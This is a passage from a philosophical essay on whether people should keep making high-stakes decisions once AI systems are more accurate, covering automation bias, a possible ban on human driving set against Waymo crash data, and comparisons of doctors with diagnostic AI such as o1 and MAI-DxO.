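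Susienka's examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Even if future AI systems became self-aware, Susienka would still ask whether people should pass their duties to something outside the relationships that created those duties. Citizens also have a stake, because people who have to apply a law to a particular defendant keep asking whether the law is a good one. A machine could repeatedly apply the law correctly and impose an excessive sentence without anyone having to ask that question.

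Susienka designed this argument for cases in which the machine and the human expert reach the same answer, so a human decision leaves the defendant no worse off. When the human is less accurate, the defendant gets the recognition but faces a higher chance of needless detention, and may well prefer freedom. Susienka accepts that AI will sometimes be the best option all things considered, and would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because human courts had a record of bias against people like them. That concession means that the right to a human decision belongs to the defendant, who can waive it, and that a judge cannot use it against a defendant who asks for the algorithm.

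It may also be possible to have both. A judge could read an accurate recommendation, satisfy herself that it is right for this defendant, and explain it to him in person. She would seem to bear the moral weight without deciding any worse. Susienka doubts that this works in practice, because the people who supervise these systems are reluctant to override them. They risk becoming what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. That worry is reasonable, but ordinary courts do not set a high standard. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study generally made up their minds before they saw the defendant.

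Susienka argues partly from the claim that probability tells us nothing about an individual case, an old objection that Meehl rejected. But a defendant can accept that a forecast is informative and still object when a court treats him only as a member of a category.

### Less harm, fewer moral agents

If machines became better than people at every decision that could seriously hurt someone, handing those decisions over would prevent a great deal of harm. But people would then largely stop being moral agents, meaning beings who make moral decisions and answer for them. They could remain moral agents by keeping the decisions, but others would suffer harm that the machines could have prevented.

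The philosopher John Danaher calls approving what machines recommend "rubber-stamping" and thinks it involves very little agency. Responsibility would fade too, because everyone involved would have a fair excuse. The doctor could say that the system was better than she was, the engineers that they had made it as accurate as they could, and the legislators that human decisions had been killing more people. Most of them would probably be relieved, since hard moral decisions bring guilt and blame. People would end up as moral patients, whom others can help or harm but who decide nothing important themselves.

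The dilemma resembles an old problem in theology. If God is perfectly good and all-powerful, why is there evil? One answer, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga defends, is that a world where people choose freely, and sometimes badly, is better than a harmless world where they can't. Anyone who finds that convincing has a reason to keep human decisions despite the harm. The comparison could also be used to argue for letting machines decide, by someone who thinks free will is not worth the suffering it causes. One important difference is that people who handed over their decisions could later take them back, if they still knew how to make them, while creatures made without free will would have no such option.

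People may lose less than the dilemma implies. They gave up private revenge long ago and let courts settle their disputes, and they are still moral agents. A woman who is no longer allowed to drive can still be generous to her neighbours or break a promise. One could reply that agency matters most when the stakes are high, so someone who decides only small matters has a rather limited kind of agency. This reply is strong if machines make every serious decision, but much weaker if they decide only about driving and bail.

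Societies can also decide one area at a time, leaving decisions to people wherever the value of making them exceeds the extra harm. This is sensible, but people would keep fewer decisions over time, because the extra harm grows as machines improve while the value of making the decisions presumably stays about the same. To protect human decisions permanently, a society would have to hold that no reduction in harm could justify the loss of agency, which is hard to accept when the harm is thousands of deaths a year.

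### Deferring out of habit

People may stop making a decision themselves even when it is formally theirs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice when other evidence contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Cockpit instruments showed the mistake, but 75% of the pilots shut the engine down, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist.

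Some people with automation bias never look at the contrary evidence, which is a form of negligence. Jovchevski and colleagues are more interested in people who do look at it and follow the machine anyway. Their case against this kind of deference has two parts, one about autonomy and one about duty:

1. People act autonomously only if they act on beliefs that are their own and that they would revise in the light of evidence.
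2. When someone's life or freedom is at stake, the person deciding owes them a justification based on the facts of their case.
3. Someone who has seen that the machine is probably wrong, but follows it because she is used to trusting it, fails on both counts.
4. So she should exercise her own judgement.

They imagine a radiologist looking at a lump in a patient's lung. The system classifies it as benign, but it has the spiky edges that often indicate cancer, and the patient has smoked for years. The radiologist believes it is probably not benign. If he sends the patient home anyway because he regards the system as a higher authority than himself, he is acting against his own judgement.

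But deferring can also be a person's own judgement. In the earlier example, the diagnostic system was usually right when it disagreed with the doctor. A doctor who follows it for that reason is acting on her own well-supported belief. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their point about inconsistency does not apply to someone who is unsure and has good grounds for trusting the system more. They reply that such trust must still respond to evidence. If she repeatedly abandons correct judgements for incorrect advice and never trusts the system less, there is reason to doubt that she is governing her own beliefs.

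In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times, but a more accurate AI could easily reverse that balance.

The part about duty is more convincing, although it protects less than it first seems to. Jovchevski and colleagues think that "the system is usually reliable" does not justify ignoring evidence about this patient, but they allow the radiologist to follow the system once he has weighed that evidence. They also accept that deference may be rational where a system clearly outperforms people at something they can't check in a reasonable time, or at all. So they are defending a duty to think about the case, which a doctor can fulfill while giving the machine's answer most of the time. A hospital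 can make even that difficult by requiring a long justification whenever doctors depart from the system's recommendation, because they may then stop seeing themselves as entitled to judge.

### Victims have autonomy too

Anyone who defends a dangerous decision by appealing to autonomy has to consider the autonomy of the people it endangers. Death ends all of a pedestrian's choices, a severe brain injury can destroy his ability to reason about his own life, and paralysis can rule out most of what he had planned to do. A commuter who had to let a machine drive would lose much less, since she would keep her job, her destination and nearly all her other choices. If autonomy is valuable, the commuter's and the pedestrian's are equally valuable, so concern for autonomy is itself a reason to prevent her from injuring him.

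Mill writes in *On Liberty* that when people gain opportunities for their own development by injuring others, they do so mostly "at the expense of the development of other people". He thinks that restraining people from this even does them some good, because it develops their capacity to care about others.

The objection is decisive when serious injury is certain or likely, but less clearly so when small risks are spread over many people. In the earlier illustration with ten million commuters, about 240 more outsiders die each year. If each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, together they lose 9,600 years of life, or a little over eight hours per commuter. Someone who simply adds up autonomy could therefore oppose a ban if a year's freedom to drive contributes more to a commuter's autonomy than eight hours of life. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for a ban.

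Many people would reject that sum because a small loss to each of ten million commuters does not seem comparable to the loss of 240 whole lives. They may be right, but they then need a view about how to share risks fairly, which they can't get just by pointing out that victims have autonomy.

### Whose benefit discretion is for

The other main objection applies to professionals. A person has authority over her own life because it is hers, but a doctor has authority over a patient's treatment in order to benefit the patient, and a judge has authority in order to serve defendants, victims and the public. If a machine would serve those people better, the professional can't object that losing the decision violates her autonomy, because she has no personal claim to keep authority she holds for their benefit.

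The word "autonomy" obscures this difference because it has several meanings. Jovchevski and colleagues use four from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and a sovereignty over one's own life that is protected by rights. A radiologist who trusts his own reading of a scan governs himself in the sense that he acts on his own judgement, but he has no sovereignty over the patient's lungs. Even if deferring makes his action less autonomous, the hospital does not necessarily wrong him by giving the decision to someone or something else.

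Doctors do have personal autonomy at work. *Ethics in conversation* (2023), an ethical assessment of a healthcare AI voice agent called Dora, counts frontline clinicians as well as patients among those whose autonomy the system could restrict. A doctor can reasonably refuse to put her name to a decision she had no chance to examine, or to carry out a treatment she believes will hurt the patient. Because these refusals concern her own conduct and conscience, they allow her to step aside but not to impose a worse treatment.

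A better defence of discretion is that it benefits people in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Judges who can depart from a formula may protect defendants from an overbearing government, and doctors who still make diagnoses can take over when the software fails. These claims about consequences need evidence, and they would justify only as much discretion as produces the benefits. The same standard applies to professionals who defer too readily. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. A judge who follows a tool to protect her career misuses her discretion as much as one who overrides it out of pride.

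### What the objections leave standing

The two objections affect the five arguments very differently.

| Argument | Victims have autonomy too | Discretion is for others' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by choosing (Mill) | Fails | Fails |
| A right to choose wrongly (Waldron) | Survives only for risks that violate nobody's rights | Fails |
| A human decision (Susienka) | Survives in part | Survives |
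| The moral-agency dilemma | Survives as one consideration to weigh | Survives, but gives no professional a personal claim |
| Judging for oneself (Jovchevski and colleagues) | Survives | The duty survives, but autonomy gives no claim to the decision |

Mill's argument applies only to choices made at one's own risk. A trainee surgeon needs practice, but the reason to let her operate is that future patients will need good surgeons. Her personal growth would not justify endangering anyone. Waldron's argument still supports the commuter if the risk she imposes is one that people may impose without consent. It does not support a doctor, because a right to define oneself does not extend to someone else's treatment.

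Susienka's argument still holds despite the point about discretion, because it rests on what professionals owe to others. It is weaker when the danger falls on a third party. If a judge gives a defendant her full attention, wrongly releases him, and he attacks a stranger, her respect for the defendant does not justify the decision to the stranger. Susienka acknowledges that judges have duties to victims as well as to defendants.

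In the moral-agency dilemma, letting people make decisions keeps them moral agents but harms the victims of their worse decisions. Counting the victims' lost autonomy adds to that harm but doesn't resolve the dilemma. However, the aim is for people in general to remain moral agents, and a society could achieve that through juries and elections, for example, without leaving any particular diagnosis to any particular doctor.

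The duty to judge is compatible with both objections, since the reason for weighing the evidence is to protect the people the decision affects. If a patient understood the odds and asked his doctor to follow the machine, he would have waived his claim to a human decision, and she would have no autonomy of her own to weigh against his. But she would still have a duty to judge, so she would have to tell him if she noticed something on the scan that the machine seemed to have missed.

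## Whether people may keep driving once driverless cars are safer

Once driverless cars are safer, a commuter who keeps driving exposes pedestrians to more risk than a driverless car would. Whether she may keep driving depends on whether people may impose that extra risk on pedestrians without their consent. The answer depends partly on how large the extra risk is, which is a question of fact. If it were negligible, hardly anyone would propose a ban.

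### How much safer the cars are

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the company whose driverless taxis Slotkin wrote about. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The reductions for serious injuries and for pedestrians were almost the same as in the figures Slotkin reported. The cars had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. These figures include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

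Waymo estimates the human figures from police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It raises the human injury rate because police never hear about roughly a third of the crashes that injure someone. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts usually have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the first makes human drivers look worse, and the second probably does too.

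Waymo has an interest in the results of its own safety studies, although it publishes its data and peer-reviewed journals have published its method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an outside check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers read hundreds of reports of incidents involving driverless cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

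The results are less clear for people outside the car. Waymo's cars had only one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Their crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate for pedestrians and 19% higher for cyclists, but neither difference was statistically significant. Waymo's longer record shows a large improvement for both groups, so the earlier counts were probably too small to show it. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps to explain why they injured so few people, but it can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries, because an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one.

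The estimated reduction in crashes depends on the benchmark used for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, while the rates that Teoh and colleagues give for the city imply about 76% fewer. Both reductions are large, but from the same crash rate, a 76% reduction leaves more than twice as many injury crashes as a 90% reduction.

Neither comparison shows how the cars would do against a careful driver like the commuter. Waymo can't calculate a separate crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had only about three fatalities at the national average.

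Both comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have recently had trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. It had already paused them in May. In June, it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and the fixes it made after that did not solve the problem.

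Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and they don't invalidate the crash figures for city streets. But they show that a car can be much safer than people on average and still fail at something almost any person can do, such as staying out of a construction site. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), adds that the software and vehicles change constantly. Earlier versions, which might have been better or worse than the current one, may therefore have driven many of the miles in the safety record.

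A general ban on human driving would require driverless cars that can handle freeways, roadworks and snow. The cities in Waymo's figures get hardly any snow, so the present evidence doesn't justify a general ban. Philosophers and lawyers who discuss such a ban usually assume a future in which driverless cars are safer almost everywhere, affordable and easy to get.

### The case for a ban

In that future, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, think that driving should be illegal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

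1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to impose risks on others without consent is much weaker.
2. The public tolerates the dangers of driving because they seem necessary for transport and convenience.
3. Once driverless cars offer the same benefits with less danger to third parties, the extra danger from a human driver is no longer necessary.
4. Imposing it will then be wrong, and the law should forbid it.

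Their evidence for the second step is the strong public support for laws against drink-driving. A drunk driver gets the same transport as a sober one but exposes everyone else to more danger, and people resent this. Sparrow and Howard think a sober human driver will one day be in the same position. They argue that companies shouldn't sell driverless cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, and that a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" once driverless cars are safer.

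The public has never demanded devices that stop cars from speeding, though these would also save many lives, and this is awkward for the argument. Sparrow and Howard reply that a speed limiter takes something away from the driver, while a driverless car frees her from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses a driverless car. This prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that refusing a driverless car is morally worse than refusing a speed limiter, since either refusal can result in a pedestrian's death.

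They expect courts to act before legislatures do. Suppose the commuter's car can drive itself, but she takes the wheel and paralyses a pedestrian. He could sue her for negligence and point out that the software would have been much less likely to hit him. He might also sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. A few successful lawsuits like these would make driving legally risky even if no law prohibited it.

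Good drivers complicate the argument for a ban. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Forcing a careful driver to use it would then increase the risk she imposes on others. Sparrow and Howard expect this stage to be short, because they think machines that are safer than the average driver will soon be safer than the best one. If it isn't short, the case for banning careful drivers has to wait until machines are safer than they are.

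In *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, a 2016 column in Verdict, the legal scholar Michael Dorf reaches a similar conclusion by counting lives. He says people might want to keep driving because they enjoy it, because it is old-fashioned, or because they feel safer at the wheel even though they aren't. He takes the last reason seriously. Flying is safer than driving over long distances, yet society lets nervous people drive because forcing them to fly would cause real distress. But he thinks saving tens of thousands of lives a year would clearly outweigh everything these drivers would lose.

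Dorf recognises that the law doesn't usually work by adding up costs and benefits. It lets people climb mountains despite the danger, and it requires cars to be "safe enough" rather than as safe as the safest model. But he argues that what counts as "safe enough" changes with technology. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and today nobody would defend selling a car without them. He also points out that many of the people driverless cars would save are in other vehicles, so the usual defence of risky hobbies doesn't apply. He predicts that a right to drive will one day sound as implausible as a right to drive drunk.

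Sparrow and Howard's argument rests on the danger to third parties, while Dorf's also counts drivers who would have killed only themselves. The harm principle excludes most of these drivers' deaths, which made up about three-quarters of the extra deaths in the earlier illustration.

### A right to drive

Libertarians have a reply that starts from the harm principle itself:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
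2. A person who drives herself instead of using a driverless car violates nobody's rights.
3. So the state may not make driverless cars compulsory.

As with Waldron's right to do wrong, the commuter might still be acting badly, even if nobody may stop her.

The first step is to interpret "harm to others" as a violation of someone's rights, mainly because a broader reading would allow far too much interference. If harm included anything that makes another person worse off, the state could forbid a woman to divorce her husband because he would be heartbroken. Under the narrower reading, the divorce doesn't count as harm, because he has no right to stay married to her.

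Defining harm as injury to someone's body or property, or a serious risk of it, would protect divorce without going that far. This definition excludes heartbreak but includes being hit by a car, and it is closer to Mill's own remark that the probability of damage to others can justify interference. Legislators could then legitimately regulate the commuter's driving whether or not it violates anyone's rights, and the remaining question would be whether a law would do more good than harm.

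The rights reading also makes the harm principle depend on a separate theory of rights. Two people can both accept the principle but disagree about taxes for public hospitals because only one of them believes in a right to healthcare. In the case of driving, the dispute is then about whether pedestrians have a right not to be exposed to unnecessary risks.

Libertarians can accept that people have some right not to be exposed to unnecessary risk, since this explains why driving recklessly through a residential street is wrong. They can also accept that a commuter who drives himself exposes others to unnecessary extra risk. But they can reply that not every unnecessary risk violates the right. A man who jogs around his neighbourhood might knock over an elderly neighbour, and he could have used the treadmill in his garage, yet he wrongs nobody by going out. So the right must cover only unnecessary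 risks above some threshold.

To show that the commuter stays below the threshold, the reply compares her with someone who drives around for fun. Let $X$ be the risk to others from a human driving a certain distance, and let $Y$ be the smaller risk from a driverless car. Someone who goes for a pleasure drive instead of watching television adds a risk of $X$, because watching television endangers nobody. Someone who drives to work instead of using a driverless car adds only the difference:

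$$X - Y < X$$

Pleasure drives don't seem to violate anyone's rights, even though they add a risk of $X$. If so, the commuter, who adds a smaller risk, doesn't violate anyone's rights either.

### Problems with the comparison

The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that only the size of an unnecessary risk matters. How easily someone could avoid the risk seems to matter too. Suppose one man has a loose roof tile that he could fix in a minute, and his neighbour has a fine old oak that is slightly more likely to fall on someone. Passers-by have a stronger complaint about the tile, because the neighbour could make them safe only by removing the tree. In the same way, a person who gives up a pleasure drive loses the whole pleasure, while a commuter who only wants to get to work loses almost nothing by taking a driverless car. The pedestrian could reasonably object to the commuter's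 driving but not to the pleasure drive, even if the commuter poses the smaller risk.

Pleasure drives may also stop seeming innocent. They seem innocent now partly because nobody has a safer way to enjoy a drive and nearly everyone accepts the current danger on the roads. Dorf's example of turn signals suggests that such judgements change when technology does. In a city where nobody had died in traffic for ten years, a man who took an old car out for fun might seem much more reckless than he would today.

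The comparison also implies that if it is acceptable for a sober human to add a risk of $X$ by driving instead of using a driverless car, then it is acceptable to do anything that adds less than $X$, which means anything that less than doubles the normal risk of driving. Most libertarians won't like this, because they want to keep the laws against speeding and drink-driving and the rule that cars must have indicator lights. They say that breaking these laws adds much more risk than $X$, but that defence doesn't cover violations that add less.

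Laws against drink-driving pass this test, because heavy drinking multiplies the risk several times. Laws requiring indicator lights probably fail it, because a driver who signalled by hand would have to be more than twice as dangerous as other drivers before the state could forbid this. The same is true of driving slightly too fast. Libertarians could lower the threshold to save these laws, but then pleasure drives might exceed it too. They could instead defend indicator lights as a convention that everyone needs to share. This defence is sensible, but it allows the state to regulate drivers who have violated nobody's rights. It could also support compulsory driverless cars, which would work better if they could all coordinate with each other.

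### Whether the risk is unnecessary

Both sides have so far granted that the commuter's extra risk is unnecessary. This assumes that a driverless car would give her the same benefits, which there are good reasons to doubt. Sparrow and Howard themselves observe that for many people, especially men, a car becomes an extension of the driver and a way to exercise agency and express a personality. They expect this to disappear when cars become transport "pods". *Please let the robots have this one*, an article in the magazine The Argument that strongly favours driverless cars, mentions a different kind of benefit, which is that a person driving her own car has no software, no cameras on every side and no large corporation between her and her destination.

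If these benefits count, her extra risk isn't strictly unnecessary, and an argument that depends on its being unnecessary fails. But a man who drives home drunk also gets a benefit that a taxi can't provide, which is having his car outside his house in the morning, and someone who speeds may love speeding. If any unique benefit were enough to make a risk necessary, almost no risk would be unnecessary, and the pedestrian's right would protect him from very little.

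The benefits of driving have to be large enough to justify the danger, and they vary a great deal between people. One driver may find the morning commute the best half-hour of the day, while another may hate it and refuse a driverless car only because she dislikes new gadgets. It would be hard to write a law that distinguishes between them, since both would say driving was important to them if their right to drive depended on it.

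People could also get some of the benefits of driving without the danger of driving on public streets. Someone who loves the feel of a car could drive on a track, and a law limiting what driverless cars record could satisfy someone who worries about surveillance. Control over where the car goes is the hardest benefit to replace. A driver who meets a flood or a riot can turn round at once, while a passenger has to rely on the software to respond correctly. Waymo's difficulties with roadworks suggest that this worry has some basis, but it will weaken if the software improves.

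### The size of the risk

The libertarian reply also depends on the extra risk being tiny. In 2014, 32,675 people died on American roads, and vehicles travelled 3,026 billion miles:

$$\frac{32{,}675}{3{,}026{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{93{,}000{,}000}$$

The death rate is usually stated as 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death per 93 million miles. It sometimes appears in this debate as one death per 1.08 million miles, probably because someone misread the usual form. That error makes the rate about 86 times too high. The correct rate makes the libertarians' case considerably stronger.

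The deaths include drivers and passengers who chose to travel with them, so only some are relevant to the pedestrian's complaint. The table uses the earlier illustrative assumptions that a quarter of the deaths are of people outside the driver's car and that a driverless car would cut every risk by 80%. The results are slightly lower than the earlier ones because the death rate was lower in 2014 than in 2024.

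| Distance driven | Any death | Death outside her car | Extra risk outside her car, compared with a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip of 10 miles | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 37 million | 1 in 46 million |
| One year, 10,000 miles | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 50 years, 500,000 miles | 1 in 185 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 930 |

The extra risk on a single trip is so small that it would be strange to say the commuter had violated anyone's rights. Over a lifetime of driving it is about 1 in 930, and few people would accept a stunt with that chance of killing a bystander, however much the performer enjoyed it. Anyone who sets a threshold for acceptable risk therefore has to say whether it applies to a trip, a year or a lifetime. The libertarian reply is about single drives, up to a road trip across the country. But a ban would stop the commuter from driving for the rest of her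 life, so it seems fair to compare her lifetime of freedom with a lifetime of risk.

A careful driver's risk would be lower than these figures. In 2016, crashes involving a drunk driver accounted for 28% of American road deaths. Excluding those deaths would lower a sober driver's lifetime risk from 1 in 930 to about 1 in 1,300, and excluding deaths from speeding and distraction would lower it further.

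Counting injuries as well as deaths makes the commuter's position worse. In Waymo's human benchmark, a vehicle is in 3.77 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo's own cars. Over 500,000 miles, that is about 1.9 injury crashes for the human driver and 0.3 for the driverless car. The benchmark overstates the injuries that a typical American driver inflicts on others, because it covers busy city streets and includes crashes that were someone else's fault or hurt only the driver. Defenders of driving sometimes say that most people never hurt anyone with their cars. That is certainly true of killing, but injuring someone at some point in a lifetime of city driving is still far from a one-in-a-million event.

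### Small risks from many drivers

The risk that matters to a pedestrian is the combined risk from all drivers. If a quarter of the road deaths in 2014 were of people outside the driver's car, that was about 8,200 people in a population of roughly 319 million. The average person's risk was then 1 in 39,000 per year, or about 1 in 490 over 80 years, though each driver contributed only a tiny share of it.

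If each driver stays below the threshold, on the libertarian view none of them violates anyone's rights, and the state may not act to prevent the deaths. The same would be true with ten times as many drivers and deaths. This is hard to believe, because governments limit car exhaust even though no single car makes anyone ill, and few people think that victims of air pollution have no complaint because each car contributed so little.

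A libertarian could answer that rights are claims against particular people, and that many innocent acts can't add up to a guilty one. On this view, the state may ask drivers to reduce the total danger but may not force them to. If it could use force for the general good, the argument goes, it could also confiscate nearly all of a billionaire's fortune whenever other people would benefit more from the money, or imprison people who have survived a suicide attempt if that deterred others.

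These examples count against a state that will sacrifice anyone for any gain in total welfare, but not against the more modest view that people's freedom matters a great deal, but a large enough danger to others can outweigh a small enough loss of it. Most traffic law already seems to rest on a view like this. A speed limit restricts millions of drivers, most of whom would never have hit anyone, because it prevents many deaths and delays each driver by a few minutes.

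On the modest view, a ban could be justified one day, depending on how many people outside the car it would save, how much people still cared about driving, and whether a milder law could save almost as many.

### Proposals short of a ban

Sparrow and Howard doubt that governments could ban driving outright, even if a ban would save lives, because people are attached to their cars and keep them for about a decade. They think laws are more likely to require that new cars drive themselves and have no option for manual driving. Older cars would then disappear gradually, and nobody would have to give up a car they already own. Governments could also make it illegal to take the wheel on a public road if the car can drive itself, but then anyone who wanted to keep driving could buy a more primitive car.

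A gradual switch to driverless cars gives up some safety. Sparrow and Howard expect human drivers to learn that driverless cars always give way, and to cut in front of them. Driverless cars can transmit their next moves to each other but have to predict a person's, so some of the benefits would come only when nearly all human drivers were off the road.

Separate places for manual driving would avoid part of this problem. Private tracks would let people enjoy driving among others who had accepted the risk, much as people still ride horses at riding schools. But a track is no use to someone who values driving herself to work. A city could instead reserve its most crowded streets for driverless cars and leave the other roads open to everyone. The commuter could then drive most of the way, and the restriction would protect pedestrians where there are most of them. It would be much smaller than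 a national ban, and city officials could reverse it if the cars turned out to be worse than expected.

Stricter licensing would restrict only people who drive badly. The Argument's article opposes a ban on human driving but recommends taking licences away from more of the drivers who are dangerous. Some courts now hesitate to do this to people who repeatedly drive drunk or recklessly, because those people would have no other way to get to work or look after their children. Officials are also reluctant to stop elderly people from driving when they can no longer do it safely. Cheap driverless taxis would make both decisions much easier, because people who lost their licences could still get around.

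This proposal is probably the easiest to defend. Convictions for drunk driving are evidence about a particular person, whereas a general ban would punish careful drivers for how the average person drives. But even if the proposal had prevented every death in a crash involving a drunk driver in 2016, 72% of the road deaths that year would still have happened. Many dangerous drivers also have clean records, since crashes are rare enough that a bad driver can go years without one. And the proposal only works where driverless cars are available. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, so in most of the United States a court that takes away a licence still leaves the person stranded.

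Cars could also protect people from drivers' mistakes without replacing the drivers. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo. That prevents about one crash in eight, far fewer than a driverless car does, but the commuter can keep driving. As such systems improve, the safety gap between her and a driverless car will shrink, which will weaken the case for stopping her from driving.

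Insurance might reduce human driving without any new law. Sparrow and Howard expect insurers to charge less to people who give up the option of driving, and car-hire companies to prefer cars without steering wheels because these will be cheaper to insure and build. Driving would become an expensive hobby. A government could also charge drivers for the danger they pose to others. In the table above, a commuter's extra risk of killing someone outside her car was about 1 in 46,000 a year. If society were willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, the charge would be about $220 a year, plus an amount for injuries.

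Many drivers would happily pay a charge to keep driving, and those who didn't much care about driving would stop. The charge would be hard to make fair, because a rich driver would hardly notice it while a poor one might have to give up something she loves, even though both endanger pedestrians equally. The money could fund safer crossings or compensate people who are injured, but pedestrians still wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

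## Whether doctors may overrule a more accurate system

A doctor can ask her patient whether he accepts the extra risk of a human decision, which nobody could ask of every pedestrian at risk from human drivers. The patient usually bears nearly all the harm of a wrong diagnosis, and the autonomy at stake is mainly his. Because the doctor's discretion exists for his benefit, she should overrule a more accurate system only for a reason he could accept.

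The more accurate the system is compared with the doctor, the better the doctor's reason for overruling it has to be. In two large comparisons published in *Science* in 2026, the AI systems did better than the doctors.

### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's 2024 o1 models against doctors in six experiments. The experiment closest to ordinary practice used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each patient, o1 and two senior doctors listed the likely diagnoses from the text alone at three stages: triage, examination by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other senior doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from a machine, and they could almost never tell.

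The table shows how often each list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At triage, when the least information was available, the model led the better doctor by nine patients. By admission, it led by only two. These gaps are rough estimates, because two doctors are a small sample and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time.

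The model's lead also varied with the task. On five written cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their normal references. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must rule out early. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors must often decide who needs care first and who can go home, and the study of the 76 patients didn't test either decision.

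### Microsoft's simulated cases

Doctors normally have to build up a patient's record by deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a set of simulated cases to test how well doctors and AI systems do this. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system was given only a summary of two or three sentences and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

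A language model called the Gatekeeper held the full case file and revealed a finding only when someone asked for it. If someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because they could have taken "not available" as a clue that the test wouldn't help. Another model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counted as correct, because a diagnosis that close would have led to much the same treatment as the true one.

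Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), which announced Microsoft's first results, reported that MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases and doctors solved 20%. The comparison was rather unfair because the doctors worked without textbooks or colleagues. The study that *Science* published in October 2026 partly corrected this, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors who could use textbooks and online references solved 36% of the difficult cases, compared with 22% for doctors without them and 83% for MAI-DxO. On a separate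 set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%, so its advantage isn't confined to rare diseases.

The doctors in the study worked alone. Cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* often take several specialists to solve, and a generalist who met one in practice would refer the patient to someone else. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO diagnosed these cases more accurately than individual doctors, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a hospital's doctors working together.

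### What simulations and records leave out

The Gatekeeper answers every clear question immediately and accurately, whereas real patients forget things or are too embarrassed to mention them, and some get worse while the doctor waits for a result. All 304 of the difficult cases also end in a diagnosis that journal editors thought worth publishing. They therefore can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people, and that rate matters a great deal for a tool that millions might use.

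Studies that use written records have a different limitation. A nurse who notes that a patient looks frightened and grey has already done part of the diagnostic work, and a model that reads the note benefits from it. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested only text, while doctors also use what they see and hear. Models may not stay limited to text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) ran a model through four simulated emergencies that required it to interpret text, sound and images as events unfolded. The model stabilised the simulated patients and solved complex cases.

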